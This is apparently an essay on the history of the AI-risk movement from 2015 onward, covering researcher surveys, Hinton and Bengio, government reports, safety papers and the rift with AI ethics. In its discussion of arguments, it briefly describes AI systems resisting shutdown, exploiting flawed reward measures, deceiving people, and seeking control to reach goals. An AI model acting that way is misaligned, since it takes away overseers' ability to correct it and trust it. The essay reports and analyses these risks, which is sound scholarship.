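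No survey isolates the effect of the Puerto Rico or Asilomar conference, because nobody questioned a representative sample of AI researchers just before either one and the same people again afterwards. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, can't serve as a baseline because it came more than a year after the open letter by Russell and colleagues. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey can't either, because it sampled very different groups. Zhang and colleagues did contact some of the 2016 respondents again, but those people had already had time to hear of the letter before they were first surveyed. The later surveys also included many people who weren't in the field in 2015.

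Measuring opinion at the events would have helped only a little, because worried people are more likely to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before anyone had spoken, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. For a proper test, FLI would have had to choose its guests by lottery from a longer list and then survey everybody on the list. It had no reason to do this, since it wanted particular people to come.

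### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most important researchers to be persuaded, publicly explained why they changed their minds. Both had signed the 2015 open letter, but their positions changed most in 2023.

Hinton had heard the worry about AI long before he acted on it, when the danger still seemed half a century away. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation between him and Nick Bostrom, by then the best-known advocate of the case for AI risk. Hinton said that he expected no human-level AI before 2070 and that he was not hopeful about how governments would use it. When Bostrom asked why he kept doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

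In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years off or more, and no longer did. He gave his reasons in interviews that spring. A large language model had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model could also share what each had learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

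Hinton's explanation was mostly about the machines, and he relied on his own expertise in neural networks to interpret them. The speed at which a machine learns shows that it may surpass people, but not that it would harm them. To argue that it could, he used an argument close to Omohundro's, that gaining more control would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The movement had spent over a decade spreading that idea. He may have picked it up from them or worked it out himself, since it isn't hard to think of for someone who already expects superhuman machines.

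Bengio's case is clearer because he is known to have encountered the argument in detail. In 2019 he endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible*, calling it essential reading for anyone who cared about the future. He also had students who were worried, but he did not make the danger a priority until after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In March 2023 he signed FLI's call for a six-month pause, and in July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades.

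He later said that he should have seen the danger sooner and had ignored it because he wanted to feel good about his work. In a 2023 essay on the psychology of researchers facing these risks, he discussed how hard it is to accept that one's own research might do great harm. He said that thinking about his children and grandchild helped him overcome this difficulty.

Bengio had heard the argument from a respected colleague and recommended it to others, but he changed what he did only after ChatGPT surprised him. The earlier persuasion probably made the change quicker, because he already had an explanation of why ChatGPT might be dangerous when it appeared. Bart Selman had said something similar about researchers who came to take the subject seriously after 2009, when machines began to see and hear. These accounts were all given afterwards, and people may prefer to credit evidence for changing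 their minds rather than a friend or an open letter.

### The unconvinced

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed the same letter and saw the same language models but remained unconvinced. He has argued that these models are not close to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan well. He also thinks the desire to dominate others comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so a machine wouldn't have it unless people put it there. He expects engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

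Russell argues that a machine could resist being switched off simply to finish its task, even without a drive to dominate. The comparison with jet engines is harder to answer. Engineers improved engines by studying those that failed, and this approach works for AI as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would surely know that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips. Those who worry about AI risk agree, but reply that the system may still pursue whatever its training rewarded, as an employee may understand the purpose of a bonus scheme and still exploit its loopholes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough for people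 to find and correct many of its faults.

Some academics stayed out of the argument for reasons that had little to do with its merits. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that AI researchers got a bad reputation in earlier decades by overpromising, and that the field then became averse to predictions. A researcher trained in that tradition might refuse to speculate about disaster for the same reason she refused to promise advances.

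*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, found that they still disagreed about the risks and timing of self-improving AI, and about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

The December 2024 respondents split almost evenly on the pace of AI development. Thirty-four percent said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI advanced faster, 29 percent if it kept its current speed and 34 percent if it slowed down.

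Opinion may have shifted since then, during a year of alarming incidents, but the newer evidence is limited. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced AI slowed. About 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. But 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

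Safety researchers at the leading companies often give much higher estimates than the academics in the surveys. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

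Researchers who believe that superhuman AI is coming don't always change what they do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes colleagues who say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before.

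## 2015–2022: what governments and the public took in

The expert route was supposed to end with governments acting on researchers' advice. Their responses to a warning can range from mentioning it in a report, which requires almost nothing of them, to assigning an office to look into it, setting money aside, or passing a law that binds people who may object. California's lawmakers committed to little when they endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. The American and British governments also mostly committed to little when they wrote about losing control of AI.

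### 161 replies to the White House

On 12 October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Over the summer, officials had held five public workshops for the report, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control. Dario Amodei spoke there in the same month that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out. Officials also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from the comments on safety or the long term.

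Nick Bostrom offered four "shovel ready" research topics: supervising a system that rarely gets feedback, interrupting one without teaching it to resist, preventing reward hacking, and inferring what people value. He could cite papers from that year for three of the four. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers trained to think like security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He thought machine-learning researchers had too little of this habit because in their field it was often quicker to build something and see what happened. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding so that work on learning people's values could start before serious problems appeared.

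The professional societies were sceptical about superintelligence. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the idea, and that prominent people from other disciplines had been spreading Bostrom's version of it in the media. AAAI's president had signed the open letter only eighteen months earlier. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said that superhuman AI was decades away and might never arrive.

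Smith still called safety research urgent and wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely machines could make decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them, a more restrictive step than any proposed in the open letter.

In another reply, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". He then quoted FLI's statement that the best course was to speed up safety research, not to impede AI. FLI had meant this moderate statement to reassure AI researchers, but it was just as useful to a sceptic who wanted officials to stop talking about catastrophe.

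### "Little impact on current policy"

The National Science and Technology Council described the danger more bluntly than the open letter had. If superintelligent machines controlled critical systems, it wrote, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But it associated this fear with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and said "many researchers" held a more positive view, in which AI systems work as safe and helpful assistants. A *Popular Science* headline about Bill Gates had made a similar division. The campaign to recruit credentialed researchers was meant to end that division, yet the council mentioned no worried AI researchers in this passage. It cited Russell and Norvig's textbook only for its classification of AI systems.

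The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

This argument works well for research, since people can want better ways to verify software whether or not they fear extinction. It fails for measures that only people who fear extinction would support, such as forbidding a company to build a more powerful system until it can show that people will keep control of it. Bostrom, Critch and Goodfellow had asked for research, training and money, so the council could claim that the policies were the same without rejecting any of their requests.

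The council also thought there was plenty of time. It accepted what it called a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person at every cognitive task, was at least decades away. The covering letter called such a system very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least an even chance by 2040, and those researchers could hardly have thought it very unlikely just four years earlier.

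The recommendations show more clearly what the council saw as the government's job. It wanted the president's office to publish a further report on automation and employment by the end of the year, and it told federal agencies to take extra care that any AI system they used to make important decisions about individuals was effective and fair. But it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of safety engineering. The council quoted the five problems from *Concrete Problems* in full and wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it was safe and controllable, a demanding standard that it did not ask anyone to enforce.

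The movement had more influence on a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The plan quoted the research priorities that had accompanied the open letter, and cited them again, with *Concrete Problems*, to support more investment in safety. A passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" warned that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software. It called for research on ways to check that such a system still behaved as its designers had intended, to confine it during testing, to let it infer people's values, and to give it values that would provably survive its changes to itself.

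These were close to the problems that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had listed, and the citations make this the best-documented case of the movement's papers reaching a government. The passage included no sum of money, agency or deadline, but a researcher could still use it to show a grant officer that the subject belonged in federal science. Russell was pressing for similar language at the National Science Foundation at the time.

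When *Wired* asked President Obama about AI risk and Bostrom's book, he mentioned conversations with people like Elon Musk, according to MIRI. He thought it was prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but expected general intelligence to take 30 years, 50 years, or forever. He said future generations would "see it coming and figure it out", and that he had told his national security staff to worry more about nearer threats.

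Waiting for signs makes sense only if people will recognise them. The researchers the council consulted had suggested several, including a robot that could do the full range of housework and a single method that replaced many specialised ones. Large language models later came fairly close to the second, because one kind of training produced programs that could translate, summarise and write code. Researchers still disagreed about whether general AI was near.

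### From the House of Lords to Whitehall

The House of Lords committee report *AI in the UK* came out on 16 April 2018. Its summary, as quoted in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network, a business group, objected, and it cited Stephen Hawking first in support of taking superintelligence seriously.

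Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent the peers written evidence, with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, and the centre's sister institute at Cambridge also sent evidence. This gave both institutes the access to decision-makers that Belfield later listed among the strengths of the AI community. The peers still took the opposite view on superintelligence. They may have found the evidence weak, or given more weight to witnesses who thought the subject a distraction.

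*AI*, an article by a member of the Lords committee for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), explained the background to the committee's inquiry. It began with the almost daily news about AI and the warnings of Musk and Hawking, then contrasted these with the view of Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft who trusted the market to solve everything. Readers would have seen a disagreement between a physicist and some businessmen. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) presented ethics as the main theme of the committee's report. The committee also advised against general AI legislation for the time being, preferring to leave each industry to its existing regulator, and the government agreed.

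Three years later, ministers sounded quite different. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" is the movement's own vocabulary. Ten years earlier, Luke Muehlhauser had warned that the Singularity Institute's private terms would put academics off, and now a government was using a related term without defining it. The strategy's next paragraph covered deepfakes, targeted misinformation and attacks on infrastructure, dangers it described as "here and now".

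Unlike the American council's assessment of superintelligence, the strategy also assigned tasks to officials. The Office for AI was to coordinate departments' work on assessing long-term safety and risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials were to work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

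These tasks were assessments, and the section on long-term risk gave them no budget or deadline, although another part of the strategy mentioned £1 million for research on data trusts (arrangements for managing shared data). The section also put no new duty on companies developing AI. The one law it cited was the National Security and Investment Act, which ministers meant to use against a few worrying "actors". Such a law can stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a dangerous system, but it doesn't address systems that well-meaning owners can't control.

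It is hard to trace who persuaded ministers to include that sentence. The UK government credited its AI Council, a group of independent experts, with a key role in the overall strategy, but the section on long-term risk names no researcher or institute. Belfield reported in 2020 that the AI community had contributed to more than 30 national and international strategies. The community he described included far more than the people worried about extinction, so the figure shows that governments were consulting AI experts in general.

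### What the public had heard

A poll can make people look more worried than they are, because most will call a danger important once an interviewer has brought it up. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that the American public rated managing value alignment as more important than AI researchers did, even though the movement had spent years trying to persuade researchers and hardly any time on the public. But the survey's definition of value alignment covered safety in general, and few people would tell an interviewer that the safety of a machine is unimportant.

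A voter may tell an interviewer that safe AI is very important, and say the same about lifts and tap water, but name rents when asked for the most urgent problem facing the country. The answer about urgency shows her priorities, which are more likely than her stated concern to affect how she votes. AI researchers have shown the same gap, since very few name existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

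In a *Wired* interview quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), Obama said most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity and were asking whether a machine would take their job. He cited no poll, but a president has good reason to notice what voters complain about. The White House's own five workshops drew just over 2,000 people in person, and 3,500 more watched the Washington session online, in a country of more than 300 million.

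Far more people must have come across AI risk in the news. Koenig complained to the White House that journalists concentrated on spectacular successes and failures, science fiction scenarios and the opinions of "celebrity non-experts", and that this had made parts of the public fear superhuman machines. Smith made a similar complaint on behalf of AAAI. Both men may have overestimated the effect of the coverage, but they were probably right about whom journalists quoted. Obama mentioned Musk, and the Lords committee member began with Musk and Hawking. Politicians had heard of AI risk mainly from famous people outside the field, although the technical papers did reach the officials who write research plans.

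### Would a public campaign have worked?

Bill Hibbard had criticised the Asilomar principles for asking developers for too little openness. In SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, a page on a University of Wisconsin website, he recalled arguing in a 2002 book that the public should learn about AI and control its development democratically. He thought the White House's recommendations on openness were weak because officials had underestimated AI's impact.

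Hibbard's position suggests that governments may have responded weakly because working through experts left nobody outside the field to demand more. Officials could set superintelligence aside in 2016 because no voters would punish them for it. Jobs mattered to voters, and the White House promised another report on jobs within months. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven also got a decision from their company, because managers needed to keep them.

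These comparisons aren't conclusive. Economists had data on automation and wages, but nobody had data on superintelligence, so even a government that ignored public opinion might have studied jobs first. The National Science and Technology Council's stated reasons were that general AI was decades away and that the policies would be the same in any case, neither of which concerns voters. If those were its real reasons, more public alarm might have led to a more reassuring report with the same policies. But officials seldom write down that a problem has no constituency, so the published text can't show whether public opinion influenced them.

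Another explanation is that people had too little to react to. The AI of 2016 labelled photographs and played Go, so a public campaign would have had to ask voters to fear systems that were still a distant prospect. Any journalist who checked with AAAI would have heard that most researchers were sceptical. A campaign might also have alarmed the researchers whose help the movement needed, since Smith was already warning the White House not to let "false perceptions of threat" curtail AI research.

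Some months after ChatGPT's release, a UK Parliament committee opened an inquiry into large language models, explaining that they had now "entered the public consciousness". But the committee planned to study the following three years and to look at the here and now rather than the future. Even after millions of people had used ChatGPT, politicians did not automatically turn their attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

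FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence attracted far more signatures than the Asilomar principles had, which seems to support the second explanation. But that call also made a specific demand, while the 2015 open letter had asked only for more research, so a reader frightened by a headline about Musk and Hawking had nothing to demand of a politician. The years of news coverage before ChatGPT therefore tested whether alarming stories would create a movement by themselves, not what an organised campaign with a clear demand could have done.

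The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which Russell also supported, is the nearest thing to such a test. Belfield dates the formal launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to early 2013. By the end of that year, the countries that negotiate limits on certain conventional weapons had agreed to consider the subject. The campaigners talked privately with diplomats and used viral videos and a 2015 open letter, which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. By 2020 they had not won a ban, but they had put weapons that no army was yet using on the international agenda.

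The campaigners had advantages that a campaign on AI risk would have lacked. Anyone can picture a robot that shoots people. The campaigners could copy earlier efforts against landmines and cluster munitions, and a diplomatic forum for such questions already existed. Their success still counts against the strongest form of the second explanation, that people will not take up a danger before they can see it. It is consistent with a weaker form, that a campaign would have got AI risk discussed but not got a law passed.

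Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Answers to an open poll question about the country's most urgent problem, worded the same before and after ChatGPT's release, would show whether some people already saw AI risk as a priority or came to see it as one only when the chatbots arrived. Internal government papers might show whether officials who read the experts' submissions thought the argument was wrong, thought it could wait, or saw no political reason to act.

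Neither would show what outreach could have changed. To learn that, researchers would have had to pick people at random in, say, 2018, give half of them Russell's argument and something specific to ask of their representatives, and check months later how many had asked. If the two groups had looked alike by then, the second explanation would be much stronger. Comparing the groups again in 2023 would have been more interesting. Yoshua Bengio's earlier reading of Russell probably helped him change course quickly after ChatGPT. People who had heard the argument in 2018 and forgotten about it might also have reacted faster than the rest when the chatbots came, in which case early outreach would have been useful even though it had seemed to fail.

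## 2015–2022: what was left unsaid to gain acceptance

Technical papers on AI safety rarely mentioned that AI might kill everyone, even when their authors worried about it. Andrew Critch and David Krueger pointed this out in June 2020 in the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

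Their review of five earlier agendas supports this. They found no direct discussion of existential risk in the priorities document that accompanied the 2015 open letter, or in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A 2018 agenda on training AI systems with human feedback, led by Jan Leike of DeepMind, discussed neither extinction nor any smaller global catastrophe. The other two agendas came from MIRI. The 2014 one had "superintelligence" in its title but mentioned nothing worse than "catastrophic damage", and the 2016 one cited Bostrom's book in its introduction. MIRI had openly published its fears for years, but in these agendas it adopted the conventions of academic papers, as Luke Muehlhauser had recommended in 2011.

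Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons for the silence. Human survival involves so many people, living and future, that a single researcher can hardly make it a goal. Most research that might help prevent extinction also applies to smaller problems, which make more concrete examples. Computer scientists didn't usually write about the harm their work might do; a group of them had complained in 2018 that this was like doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. Finally, science fiction had made the subject embarrassing for some academics. Only this last reason is about respectability, so the silence was not necessarily a tactic.

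### A paper and its author's notes

The tactic is on record in one case. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) justified its agenda by pointing out that machine-learning systems were growing rapidly and that people were using them in "high-stakes settings". John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its co-authors, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*.

The lead author, Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley, explained the wording in notes for the *Alignment Newsletter*, most of whose readers already knew the argument for AI risk. He wrote that the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because it would alienate readers. To prevent "needless dismissiveness", he and his co-authors had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe". He then listed the dangers he thought each kind of research would reduce.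 Some of these dangers appear below beside the descriptions in the paper's abstract.

| Description in the paper's abstract | A danger Hendrycks named in his notes |
|---|---|
| Robustness: "withstanding hazards" | A powerful AI system exploits flaws in the measure people use to judge its work |
| Monitoring: "identifying hazards" | AI systems deceive people or go rogue, or somebody engineers a deadly microorganism |
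| Alignment: "steering ML systems" | People choose the wrong values for AI systems and can't change them later |
| "Reducing deployment hazards" | Software flaws let powerful models spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

The paper included some of this. Hendrycks noted, for example, that it explicitly connected robustness with systems that exploit flawed measures. Hendrycks later co-wrote a forum post that covered many of the same problems, this time giving existential risk as the reason to work on them. According to the post, much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of the subject.

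It is harder to show that *Concrete Problems* left things unsaid in the same way. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, talked openly in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) about how AI could threaten humanity's existence. But the interview came five years after the paper, which he wrote with five other people, so it can't show what he would have liked to include in 2016.

Amodei and colleagues defended leaving out extreme scenarios by arguing that a discussion of accidents doesn't need them. This was a good defence, because a method that stops a car from hitting cyclists works whatever danger its inventor had in mind. Critch and Krueger accepted the argument and thought the overlap with everyday problems would help researchers work together.

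A reader who doesn't know the purpose of a method may apply the wrong test to it. Critch and Krueger warned that techniques that work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Switching off a faulty machine is a fine strategy for a warehouse robot, but it may be politically impossible for a system that runs a country's food distribution, and it won't work on a system that can plan to prevent it. If a paper reports success with the robot and doesn't mention a larger purpose, a reviewer has no reason to ask whether the method would work on those other systems.

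The silence also kept colleagues from learning what the authors believed. The open letter had made it common knowledge that respected researchers valued safety work. A paper like *Unsolved Problems* reinforced this, but a reader could finish it without realising that its lead author was worried about extinction. This may partly explain why, as Severin Field's survey suggests, so many researchers came to support safety research without knowing the argument for AI risk.

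Hendrycks probably judged his audience correctly, but nobody tested whether a franker version would have done worse. The researchers who rated writings on AI risk for Vael Gates and Collin Burns in 2022 did like some essays that openly discussed the danger.

Authors were becoming franker by then. Critch and Krueger had organised their agenda around human extinction, partly because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, but they avoided relying on the idea of superintelligence and declined to argue that extinction was likely. In June 2022, nine months after *Unsolved Problems*, Hendrycks and Mazeika named existential risk in the title of their paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They still attributed the most alarming claims to others, writing that "some say" building systems more powerful than people is like playing with fire. ChatGPT had not yet come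 out, so it can't explain the change.

### Problems that fit in a paper

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He thought safe systems would come from many small improvements, more than a few people worried about extinction could make alone. He therefore planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige, and to leave out what he called "alignment philosophy arguments". But academic prestige comes mostly from publishing, which may affect the problems researchers choose.

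Participants in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about how much this matters. The opening post conceded that universities are slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with credentials. They are also how the world distinguishes knowledge from quackery, and they train young researchers. Its author thought writing papers would force people to solve concrete problems instead of discussing in general terms how they want things to turn out.

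A commenter, Simon, replied that researchers who have to publish will study what they can do with current systems and pick parts of the problem they can solve quickly. For example, a doctoral student with four years could make an image classifier better at recognising blurred photographs and report a higher score within months. If she studied how to keep control of a machine that rewrites its own software, she would have no such machine to test and might finish with nothing to publish. Simon thought alignment needed breakthroughs from a few people with a very deep understanding of it. He guessed that universities might solve it in 100 years, but that people needed a solution in 10.

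The original poster answered that deep learning seemed the only viable route to general AI, so work on current systems could well apply to later ones. The large language models that followed have strengthened this argument. The poster also would rather have researchers sometimes pursue the wrong measure than have a field that could hardly measure progress. Another participant, Lukas, objected that researchers who oversimplify a problem may convince everyone that alignment is easy.

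This reflects a disagreement about what kind of problem alignment is. If it can be solved through thousands of small improvements, as Hendrycks believed, then universities are well suited to the work and muted language is a small concession for their help. But a thousand extra papers may contribute very little if alignment depends on a few insights.

A third commenter, Steven, wanted to decide case by case and was happy to fund a particular project led by a professor such as Russell or Steinhardt. But he expected a university that received money for a chair in the subject to spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to the press releases. Open Philanthropy had worried about the same thing after the first FLI grants. Steven also doubted that universities were better at solving well-defined problems. His example was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt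 to work out what a neural network computes internally, which Chris Olah and others had advanced mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic. The original poster replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. The two eventually agreed that each project should go wherever suits it best.

All this was opinion, and there is less evidence about what researchers actually studied. In the later forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author rated how neglected each problem was, and found only a handful of people studying how to make AI systems avoid gaining unnecessary power and nobody using AI to work out which values AI should pursue. But they thought getting models to report honestly what they hold to be true would be "a very easy sell" to machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks had also noticed that inverse reinforcement learning, the basis of much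 of Russell's work, had gone from very popular to neglected, perhaps because progress was difficult. These observations fit Simon's argument, although researchers may also avoid a problem because nobody has a promising idea about it.

The largest count is in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covered machines that modify themselves or resist correction and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

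We can't tell from the count whether universities drew people away from alignment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they also picked up statistical work that people would have done even if nobody had worried about AI. They left out internet forums and most preprints, where a lot of alignment research appears. We would learn more by tracking individual researchers to see whether they changed subjects when they took university jobs.

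### Help from the companies

Technology companies were involved in the expert route from the start. Five of the 11 members of the Puerto Rico conference's scientific committee worked at companies, four of them at Google or DeepMind. The programme published by the Future of Life Institute lists a session on how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", with Google's general counsel on the panel.

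This is evidence that the companies had access, but not that they controlled the result. The organisers listed no AI company among the conference's supporters. Academics outnumbered company employees on the committee and made up most of the speakers and panellists in the session on legislation. The open letter didn't mention regulation or slowdowns, which suited the companies. But Tegmark didn't want a slowdown either, so FLI could have written the same letter without anyone from Google.

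The 2020 agenda by Critch and Krueger, both then at universities, shows what researchers could ask of companies. One of its 29 research directions was to find out how much computing power, data and other resources a group would need to build a system that people could not control. Governments could then require groups above that level to register and accept outside audits. Critch and Krueger expected society eventually to sort work into four categories: obviously safe, needing the developer's own precautions, needing outside oversight, and forbidden. *Concrete Problems*, written mostly by company researchers, had nothing comparable, but neither did MIRI's purely technical agendas, so the omission isn't good evidence of company influence.

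In return for cooperating, the movement got safety researchers inside the organisations building the most advanced systems. This access became more valuable as the systems improved. Evan Hubinger, who has worked at both MIRI and Anthropic, made this point in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews with 17 people in the field. He defended MIRI's early theoretical work on the grounds that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was all experimental once such models existed, and companies owned most of those models.

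The interviews also contain the clearest complaints about lost independence. They took place between March 2023 and February 2024, after ChatGPT had changed how people saw the companies. The interviewer chose people partly by who was easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore record what some insiders came to think, but not how common those opinions were in 2015 or even in 2023.

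Five of the 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Daniel Filan, the podcast host, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three interviewees thought safety researchers were too close to the companies. A researcher whose employer is racing to build advanced AI has a reason to hope that the company wins, and some contracts limited what employees could say about their company, sometimes for life. Adam Gleave wanted more voices independent of business, for instance in universities.

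Environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside, while AI safety researchers mostly try to make AI companies more careful from within. Filan found it hard to tell which approach works better. The answer depends partly on what the companies would have done without the safety researchers. If Google and others would have built the same systems anyway, having safety researchers on staff is a gain. If safety concerns helped create companies that then sped up the race, the harm may outweigh the gain.

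People who know the technology well disagree even about how much a single technique mattered. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a Less Wrong discussion, a commenter argued that the technique was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter guessed that it had done as much to advance AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought the technique mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. Nobody can test which of them is right, because nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone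 without the technique.

### The rift with AI ethics

Scholars of AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions in hiring or policing and surveillance without consent. They might have been natural allies of AI safety researchers, since both groups think companies release AI systems with too little care, but many objected to how the safety movement ranked dangers and whom it consulted.

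Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the objection about ranking the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It holds that money, talent and public attention are limited, so devoting them to a speculative future catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI is harming now, many of whom belong to marginalised groups, and delays justice for them. Safety researchers could reply that extinction would also kill everyone the ethicists want to protect. The strength of that reply depends on how likely extinction is, and AI researchers disagree widely about this.

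Some safety researchers made matters worse. Two interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that many in the field had been too quick to dismiss worries about racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction was "infinitely more important". Hendrycks had warned in his notes that the alignment community would not grow if it sneered at people working on near-term problems.

The complaint about consultation concerned both the invitation-only format of meetings like Asilomar and the idea of alignment itself. Aligning AI with "human values" leaves open which humans choose them. Critch and Krueger noticed that four of the five agendas they reviewed did not directly address AI systems that serve several people with different interests. Software that helps a landlord choose tenants, for example, may do exactly what the landlord wants and still treat applicants unfairly. This would be a success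 under an agenda about obeying the operator, but an ethicist would start with the applicants. Gillian Hadfield, another interviewee, thought safety researchers would not have assumed a common set of human values if they had consulted social scientists, who see norms as the result of how people deal with one another.

Engineers also complained that ethics researchers' demands for justice or inclusivity, even if right, might not specify what a programmer should change in a model's training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

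The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research is well documented. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if researchers in two fields of similar size chose co-authors at random. The links between the fields also depended on very few people. Without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7 percent.

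The map makes the two camps look more separate than they are, because Roytburg and Miller classified people by keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. The published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to one camp.

The map also doesn't show what caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller believe the two arguments caused it, but safety and ethics researchers also trained in different disciplines and often attend different conferences. Their paper counts don't obviously support the claim that safety crowded out ethics, since they found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. But these totals can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without competition from safety, or where the money and newspaper coverage went.

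Some critics reject the idea of a split. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Blue and Hogan named among those missing from Asilomar, published a 2023 essay titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it as an example of researchers questioning whether the AI safety community has contributed anything distinctive.

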